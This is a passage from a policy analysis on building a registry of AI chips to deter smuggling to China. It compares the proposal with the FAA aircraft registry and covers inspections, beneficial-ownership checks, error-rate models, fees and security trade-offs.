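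Random inspection is the obvious substitute, and CNAS designed its mail-in version around this problem. The owner gets so little notice that a chip in China or Russia could arrive in time, if at all, only by a route that would attract attention. Removing one chip in 2,000 each year would hardly disturb a data center that already replaces perhaps one in 20. Announced visits would be weaker. Rehman objects that the "periodic" audits in the committee's bill would give an owner time to move hardware, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that the objection is sound.

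Commerce could check many more chips by using a location signal. In one design, a trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. That can show that the chip isn't in China, but not who owns or rents it. Chips in a data center cut off from outside networks for security couldn't reply, so Commerce would need another way to distinguish them from smuggled chips.

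Large clusters can be detected to some extent by their power use. At about 700 watts each, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw 7 megawatts before cooling. Shavit suggests looking for undeclared chips by inspecting data centers identified by other signals. A few servers in an office would escape detection, but they matter less for training the largest models.

In one respect, the government could have more control over a chip than over an airplane. An unregistered airplane can't lawfully fly, but it still works. In one version of Shavit's logging system, a chip has to send a record to a central server and can't resume work until the server acknowledges it. A similar design could stop a chip that had no valid registration. The Chip Security Act as introduced required Commerce to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function, and whether those methods would create new security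 weaknesses. A fault in a system for disabling chips could shut down thousands of lawful chips at once, faster than the FAA's ruling on Southern Aircraft Consultancy grounded hundreds of airplanes.

### Why a chip buyer might not file

Aircraft buyers file ownership papers because they can't legally fly until they do, and because a buyer who doesn't record the purchase can lose the aircraft to a later buyer. Neither reason applies to chips, because running one requires no certificate and the special federal rule under which the Shackets lost doesn't cover ordinary goods.

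Lenders also have less reason to support a registry for chips than for aircraft. In the United States, a bank that takes chips as security normally protects its claim against others by filing a notice with a state office under the borrower's name. The notice doesn't have to list serial numbers, and the bank doesn't have to refile it elsewhere when the chips move. The bank therefore has little need for a federal chip record, and no reason to insist that its borrower keep one up to date.

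Filing may even hurt an owner abroad who wants to resell, because the request can be refused, while an owner who sells without asking may face no penalty. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says past smuggling of US technology to China rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. The March 2026 arrests may make owners less willing to take that risk, but two cases are a small deterrent compared with the profits from reselling chips during a shortage.

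Inspections could give chip sellers a reason to report sales, one that aircraft sellers never had. If BIS chose to inspect a chip that its listed owner had already sold, the owner would have to explain why it was missing. At one inspection a year for every 2,000 chips, an owner who had sold 100 without reporting it would have about a 5 percent chance of facing such an inspection within a year. The chance would be 39 percent for 1,000 chips and over 99 percent for 10,000. The pressure would fall mostly on large sellers, which suits export control, but it depends on the seller still being in business and within BIS's reach.

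The two registers also differ in whose property they cover. The FAA registers aircraft that belong, at least on paper, to Americans, while CNAS's registry would cover chips held by foreigners. The FAA can revoke a certificate, and American owners can face action in US courts. Commerce can cut off a foreign company's future purchases, which is a serious threat to a cloud provider but almost none to a shell company that will never order again.

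Other governments would also have less reason to help track chips. Aviation authorities need each other's records when an aircraft moves from one country's register to another's, but China has no such interest in the US chip controls. Beijing denounced the measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

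### Where chips are easier to track

The first entry for a chip would be much more reliable than most entries in the aircraft registry. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips miniaturized enough for efficient AI training in 2023, according to Shavit, and a few companies sold nearly all of these chips. Those companies know what they made and whom they shipped it to, so BIS could begin with their lists instead of waiting for each owner to register. The FAA has no such lists for the tens of thousands of home-built airplanes in its registry.

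Chip buyers are also easier to deal with than aircraft owners. Many of the errors in the FAA's aircraft registry came from owners who moved, died or forgot to report changes. Most AI chips go to data-center operators, which have staff to keep inventories and businesses that depend on buying more chips. A cloud company could update 100,000 entries with a single file, and doing so every month would largely keep its records from going out of date as the FAA's did.

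Both 2023 proposals would exempt very small buyers to keep the work manageable. CNAS suggested a limit of eight chips. An exemption would reduce the work, but 1,250 purchases of eight chips add up to 10,000 chips. When discussing a similar limit for licenses, CNAS acknowledged that smugglers could ignore a ban on splitting orders.

Concentration in the industry makes tracking less easy once the chips leave the first buyer. Server makers, distributors and brokers stand between the factory and many users, and the Super Micro case concerns a co-founder of one of the firms that a ledger would depend on for honest reports. The FAA excused aircraft dealers, who held a similar position, from registering their stock.

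Screening might work better on chips, because misuse appears to be more common. Even at the peak that Romero described, drug aircraft would have been about 0.04 percent of the US register. CNAS estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, which would be 0.1 percent to a few percent of the stock even if the stock were 10 million. If misuse is more common, a far larger share of the flags from an equally good screening test would be correct, and investigators would waste less time on lawful owners.

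## What the aircraft record implies for the design of a chip ledger

Proposals for a chip ledger mostly agree on what it should contain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that owners register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and update the entry at every sale. The paper rates this as highly feasible in under a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add each owner's stated use for the chips, which auditors could compare with usage logs and building entry records.

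A chip ledger could plausibly be opened in a year, but keeping it accurate is harder. By 2010, the FAA had found that a third of its aircraft registration records were questionable.

In 2025, CNAS drafted a rule for reporting chip transfers. Whoever owned the chips before a transfer would have to make sure that BIS received each item's serial number, along with the name, address and telephone number of the new owner and of whoever owned or ran the building where the item was going. The report would be due by the end of the month after the transfer. The rule would apply only to changes of owner or location that involved a foreign place or company and more than 100 items in three months.

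The draft is a useful starting point, but it shares some of the aircraft registry's weaknesses. The changes suggested below are inferences from what went wrong with aircraft, and neither GAO nor the FAA proposed them for chips.

### Checking the buyer

The FAA once registered an aircraft to an LLC with a member called "John Doe". To avoid this, the operator of a chip ledger should at least confirm, before a new buyer's entry takes effect, that the company exists, that the person signing for it is real, and that someone can find the company at its address. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes approved buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses, so approval alone doesn't show that anyone made these checks.

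Checking every sale would slow legitimate trade, and the FAA's backlog of more than six months in 2022 shows how long the delays can get. It would be better to check each owner once, and again when its details change. Established companies could then buy and sell immediately, while new ones waited to be checked.

The buyer and the seller should also both confirm each transfer. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a proposal for a non-profit chip register, would require the buyer's confirmation because a seller could otherwise falsely claim to have passed the chips on. The seller's confirmation would guard against fraud like that of the broker who forged sales of 22 aircraft their owners had not sold. An automatic message to each party's verified account would make both kinds of fraud much harder.

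### The people behind the buyer

A bank registered a jet for a company in the British Virgin Islands. Identity checks wouldn't have revealed who owned the jet, because the bank was real and would have passed them. The ledger therefore also needs the beneficial owner's name. CNAS's draft calls only for the next owner, which could be a shell company.

A chip ledger that identifies owners above a set threshold should also require the name of at least one person who controls the company, as US banks already do for their customers. GAO wanted the FAA to identify anyone who owned more than 25 percent of an aircraft, but four people with exactly 25 percent each would all escape that rule.

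Officials should be able to learn who owns a very large chip importer without waiting for a research group to piece it together from corporate data. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, examined Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. The report found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. This isn't evidence that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

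Exporters already collect some of this information. According to Mayer Brown (2026), applicants for certain export licenses must identify their customers' end users in China and seven other jurisdictions, including their addresses, ownership and intermediaries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says licensees must also restrict resale, but it raises doubts about enforcement. A ledger could start with the information from these applications, and it would also make someone responsible for updating the record when the chips are resold.

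CNAS argues that current rules encourage companies to know as little as possible about who ultimately owns exported chips, because penalties depend partly on whether a violation was willful. Sellers would gain less from staying ignorant if BIS refused to complete a transfer until the buyer had named its beneficial owner.

A chip ledger should also record the operator, since the largest aircraft trustees mostly couldn't tell auditors who their foreign clients were or where to find them. CNAS's draft would identify whoever runs the building that houses the chips. But it doesn't count loans and leases as changes of ownership, so a company could lease out a server for years without reporting it if the server didn't move. A ledger could reasonably require a report when someone leases a whole server for more than about a month. Reporting everyone who rents a chip by the hour would be impractical,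 but cloud companies could keep those records for investigators to request.

### One identifier for each person and company

In 2017, the Treasury sanctioned a Venezuelan official for drug trafficking and froze the assets of a US LLC that belonged to the official's front man. The FAA put a warning on the LLC's aircraft record, but it kept dealer records separately, and the warning didn't carry over to them. According to GAO, the FAA then issued the LLC a dealer's certificate, which the LLC held for a year.

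A chip ledger could prevent this by giving each person and company one number and using it whether they appear as a buyer, seller, beneficial owner or reseller. Names alone don't reliably identify people. FAA agents told GAO that they struggled every day to identify people with common names, hyphenated names or several surnames. The ledger must also store names as searchable text, not as scans, which is how the FAA kept its trust agreements.

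Shared numbers would help most with people who set up companies for others. GAO describes a lawyer who formed several corporations, served as their director and registered aircraft through them. The Treasury later sanctioned people associated with two of the companies, and the government seized an aircraft belonging to another. A search for the lawyer's number would have found all three companies. The lawyer may not have known what his clients were doing, but the next company he set up would have deserved a closer look.

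Officials also need the power to act when a buyer matches a sanctions list. The FAA told GAO that it couldn't refuse or revoke a registration solely because the owner was under sanctions. A law creating a chip ledger should specify whether a match blocks a transfer, delays it or only alerts an investigator. Otherwise, officials might identify a sanctioned buyer and still have to record the transfer.

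### How quickly entries go out of date

Even with good checks at the start, some owners won't report later sales. A simple model shows how much periodic reconfirmation would help. Let *s* be the share of chips sold each year, *u* the share of those sales that nobody reports, and *T* the number of years between reconfirmations. Unreported sales make a share *s* × *u* of the entries wrong each year. If owners' reconfirmation dates are spread evenly, the average entry was last confirmed *T*/2 years ago, so at any given time:

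share of entries that are wrong ≈ *s* × *u* × *T* ÷ 2

Suppose that owners sell 10 percent of chips each year and 20 percent of those sales go unreported. These are the results for a ledger of 1 million chips:

| Time between reconfirmations | Share of entries wrong | Wrong entries |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.08% | About 800 |
| One year | 1% | 10,000 |
| Three years | 3% | 30,000 |
| Seven years | 7% | 70,000 |

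The 10 and 20 percent rates are invented, because nobody keeps a central count of chip resales. The model assumes that both rates stay constant and every reconfirmation corrects every error. It leaves out other errors, such as old addresses and unreported scrapping. It also double-counts chips with two unreported sales between reconfirmations, but correcting this lowers the seven-year figure only to about 6.7 percent.

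The assumption about perfect correction matters much more. If each reconfirmation fixed only four in five wrong entries, the long-run average share of wrong entries would rise to 4.5 percent with a three-year interval and 10.5 percent with a seven-year interval. The FAA's forecasts for aircraft rose more steeply, from 5.7 percent to 21.7 percent, so the simple formula may understate how much errors increase with a longer interval.

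Reconfirmation is also least likely to correct the entries that matter most, because an owner who has knowingly sold chips to a smuggler will say the chips are still in the building. If owners deliberately conceal one in ten unreported sales, and reconfirmation never corrects those entries, the ledger would gain 2,000 wrong entries a year, or 10,000 after five years, however often owners reconfirmed.

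Frequent reconfirmation would still make the 10,000 deliberately false entries easier to find. If owners reconfirmed every three years, carelessness would add another 27,000 wrong entries and would explain most of the missing chips an inspector found. If they reconfirmed monthly, carelessness would add only about 750, and a missing chip would nearly always mean that somebody had lied.

Large cloud companies could reconfirm their records every month and small firms once a year. Officials shouldn't treat silence as confirmation, which was the flaw in the FAA's old three-yearly reports. If an owner didn't reply, officials could mark its chips as unconfirmed and stop it from registering new purchases until it did.

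### Matching the entries to real chips

Before the 2013 audit, the FAA wasn't checking its records for duplicate serial numbers. A chip ledger's operator should compare its entries with makers' shipment lists from the start, and then with the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to the accounting that governments use for nuclear material. For each owner, the sum would be:

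chips that should be there = chips at the last count + chips received − chips sold − chips scrapped

Suppose a data-center company had 10,000 chips at the last count. Since then, it has received 2,000 and reported selling 500 and scrapping 100, so it should have 11,400. If inspectors find only 11,150, the company has to explain the missing 250. It could hide the gap by overstating the number scrapped, so the ledger should accept a chip as scrapped only when the maker or an approved recycler confirms receiving it.

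The count has to include only working chips. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants in the Super Micro case set out thousands of replica servers where a southeast Asian buyer was supposedly storing real ones. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to transfer serial-number stickers to the replicas before a Commerce Department inspection. One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

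FAA officials told GAO about a similar trick, "cloned" registrations, in which someone paints a valid N-number on a second aircraft. In both cases the number was genuine but the object wasn't the one on file. An inspector should therefore choose which chips to check, switch them on and read the number stored inside each one.

Random inspections would work particularly well against large front companies. In one smuggling route that CNAS modeled, a cloud company in Southeast Asia orders between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and sends at least 40 percent of them to China. If 40 percent were gone, an inspector who asked to see ten chips chosen at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

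Chips sold before the ledger opens are harder to deal with. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could combine older, unregistered chips with new ones and exceed a limit on computing power without a regulator noticing. The ledger would need a registration period for existing chips, perhaps with an amnesty for earlier gaps in owners' paperwork. Comparing registrations with makers' old sales lists would show which chips were still unregistered.

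### Paying for the checks

None of this is possible on a budget like the FAA's, with a $5 fee that dates from 1964. GAO estimated in 1993 that the FAA had given up about $6.5 million since 1968 by charging less than the cost of registration, but the fee didn't change. A chip ledger's fee should rise automatically with the cost of the work, so that the operator doesn't need a new regulation for each increase.

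CNAS estimates that a registry and inspections would cost $11 million a year, which works out to $11 a chip for a stock of 1 million. The simplest way to collect this might be to charge the maker $55 when it ships each chip, which would cover five years. That is about 0.14 percent of the price of a $40,000 chip, and officials could collect it from a few makers instead of thousands of later owners. First-time buyers with foreign shell companies should pay extra because they take longer to check.

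Without a fee, the money would probably have to come from BIS, which CNAS says was spending about $55 million a year on enforcing all export controls in 2025. The ledger would cost a fifth of that. BIS has many other duties, so it might well cut back on the checks first when money was short.

### Custodians and mass corrections

If custodians could register chips for clients, the loss of one custodian could disrupt as many owners as the Southern Aircraft Consultancy ruling did.

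One answer is to cap the number of entries that a custodian may hold for others, because a custodian that holds title to 100,000 chips for 2,000 clients may never have seen them. The cap shouldn't apply to companies that own and run their own chips, since even a cloud company with 100,000 chips can show them to an inspector. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that chips are easier to track in a few large data centers than among many small owners, and suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and renting them computing power instead. Concentrating chips in this way would probably make the ledger more accurate.

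A cap could also backfire by pushing clients from a careful custodian to a careless one. It may be more important that the ledger already lists each client's name and contact details. If a custodian failed its yearly check, officials could write to its clients and give them, say, 60 days to find a new custodian while their chips kept running.

Honest businesses will need mass corrections too. Under CNAS's draft, a merger may count as a change of ownership, so one takeover could alter 100,000 entries in a day. Without a good way to process changes, the FAA left five aircraft on its register until 2019 after revoking their registrations in 1971. A chip ledger's operator should be able to change thousands of entries with one order, keep the old versions, and reverse the order if it was a mistake. The operator should test this process before the first emergency.

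### One server in two ledgers

Suppose a data-center company in Malaysia sells a used server with eight accelerators for $250,000. The buyer, Larkfield Trading, is a shell company formed six weeks earlier. Its only director is an employee of the firm that set it up, and its address belongs to a registered agent. The money comes from a broker who plans to send the server to China within a week.

In a ledger run like the aircraft registry, the seller would report the sale of the server within 21 days. Larkfield, the buyer, would send in a bill of sale and a signed statement that it was eligible. An examiner would check that the names and serial numbers matched and that the seller was the last registered owner, then enter Larkfield as the new owner. The entry would be accurate because Larkfield would hold title, but the server might be in China before the examiner saw the papers. Nobody would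 have to look at the entry again for seven years.

This ledger would still have some use. A thief without a bill of sale couldn't easily register the server. If customs officers later seized it, they could use the serial number to find out that Larkfield had bought it and from whom.

With the changes described above, the seller couldn't complete the transfer until Larkfield had passed the ledger's checks. The agent's address would fail, so Larkfield would need a real one. The director would pass the identity check because he is a real person, but he would also have to say who controlled the company. If he refused, the sale would stop. If he named the broker, officials could see whether the broker was behind other recent buyers.

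He would more likely name himself. Officials might then see from his number that he directed 30 other companies, which would be a reason to look more closely, though a broker could avoid this by finding a new nominee each time. Larkfield would also have to say which data center was taking the server, and the data center would have to confirm its arrival within 30 days. By then the server would be gone, but officials would know it was missing while the payment records and the director were still easy to find.

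The 30-day check matters because random inspections would rarely reach a buyer as small as Larkfield. At CNAS's rate of one chip in 2,000 each year, inspectors would have a 0.4 percent chance of picking any of Larkfield's eight chips in a given year.

Small changes to the story affect what each ledger could reveal:

| What happens | Ledger run like the aircraft registry | Ledger with the changes |
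|---|---|---|
| The director uses a stolen identity | Missed | Probably caught at entry |
| The director lies about who controls Larkfield | Missed | Missed at entry, unless other records link him to the broker |
| The seller forgets to report the sale, and Larkfield doesn't file | Missed for up to seven years | Caught at the next reconfirmation |
| The seller hides the sale | Missed | Missed until a physical count |
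| Larkfield sends the server to China | Missed | Caught after 30 days, unless the data center lies too |
| Larkfield keeps the server in Malaysia and rents it to a hidden user in China | Missed | Missed |

Officials using either ledger would miss the last case because the owner and location could both be correct. To find the user, they would need the cloud company's customer records or a log of the chip's work. They would also miss a buyer who passed every check honestly and decided to smuggle later, at least until the next count.

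CNAS's draft rule wouldn't cover this sale, because one server is far below its threshold of 100 items in three months. The threshold reduces paperwork, but it could also miss smuggling by the other route in CNAS's model, in which vendors use shell companies to move between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. A vendor at the low end would move only 51 chips in three months. Shared identifiers would let officials add up purchases by companies with the same owner or director, but only if the ledger included the small sales.

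### Objections to a chip ledger

Determined smugglers will lie on any form. The broker behind Larkfield could pay for a clean nominee, a real office and a data center willing to confirm a delivery that never came. That might be worth doing for 1,000 servers but hardly for one. The new checks would probably stop small smugglers more often than large ones, and officials would have to rely on physical counts to catch the rest.

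Each false entry would also be evidence. A false entry in the aircraft registry helped the government seize an aircraft from a company linked to the Sinaloa Cartel. In a chip ledger, a false entry would also give an employee who knew the truth something specific to report. CNAS wants rewards for such informants, modeled on a securities program that pays them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. This argument is weaker for nominees abroad, whom US prosecutors may never reach, than for sellers like the Malaysian company, which has a business to protect and wants to keep buying chips.

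A flawed ledger could also do harm by making people too confident. The bank that lent money to the aircraft broker trusted his FAA certificates. With chips, the larger danger is that officials might approve more exports because a ledger exists. If the ledger were wrong, more chips could then reach smugglers than if there were no ledger.

The operator could reduce this risk by showing the source and date of each fact, such as "owner's statement, March 2026" or "inspector read the chip, March 2026". The operator should also inspect a random sample of chips every year and publish the error rate, which the FAA never did regularly. But officials would learn little about smuggling from an error rate of, say, 3 percent if the missing chips were concentrated among a few owners, so the results should also show how many chips inspectors couldn't find and who had registered them.

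The security objection is harder to answer. A list of where the most valuable AI chips are, and who owns them, would interest thieves, business rivals and foreign intelligence services. Auditors who tested the aircraft registry's computers in 2013 found serious weaknesses. CNAS's draft would have companies email spreadsheets to BIS, which is cheap but would leave copies of this information in many mailboxes.

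The ledger's operator could keep locations in a separate system from owners' names, log every search, and let a prospective buyer check only whether the seller is a chip's registered owner. These measures would limit the damage from a single break-in. They wouldn't protect against an official with access to everything, and BIS would need that access to investigate. A reasonable compromise might be to record the city and the data center's operator for most chips, and ask for the exact room only before an inspection.

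Foreign customers may also object to being on a US list. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that embedded tracking could lead governments and companies to prefer chips from Europe or Israel, even if those chips were no better. A ledger without a tracker in the chip would be less intrusive, but buyers worried about US oversight might not care much about the difference. The risk would grow if they could get comparable chips elsewhere.

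The best argument for a ledger is that investigators can use even a record with many errors. The aircraft registry listed a trustee instead of the real owners of the jets that carried cocaine, but reporters and agents used it to find the trustee and then the people behind the flights. Chip investigators have less to start from. Kondi used Chinese procurement records, trade data and company filings to find 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. She also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts. She thinks both counts are almost certainly too low.

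An investigator who had a smuggled chip's serial number could use a ledger to find its last registered owner in minutes. That owner might be a shell company, but the previous entry would show who sold the chip to it, and that seller would know how the shell company had paid. Getting the serial number is difficult, because a smuggled chip may spend its whole working life in a Chinese data center. The ledger would be most useful for chips that customs officers stopped on the way, or that turned up for repair or resale with their serial numbers still readable.
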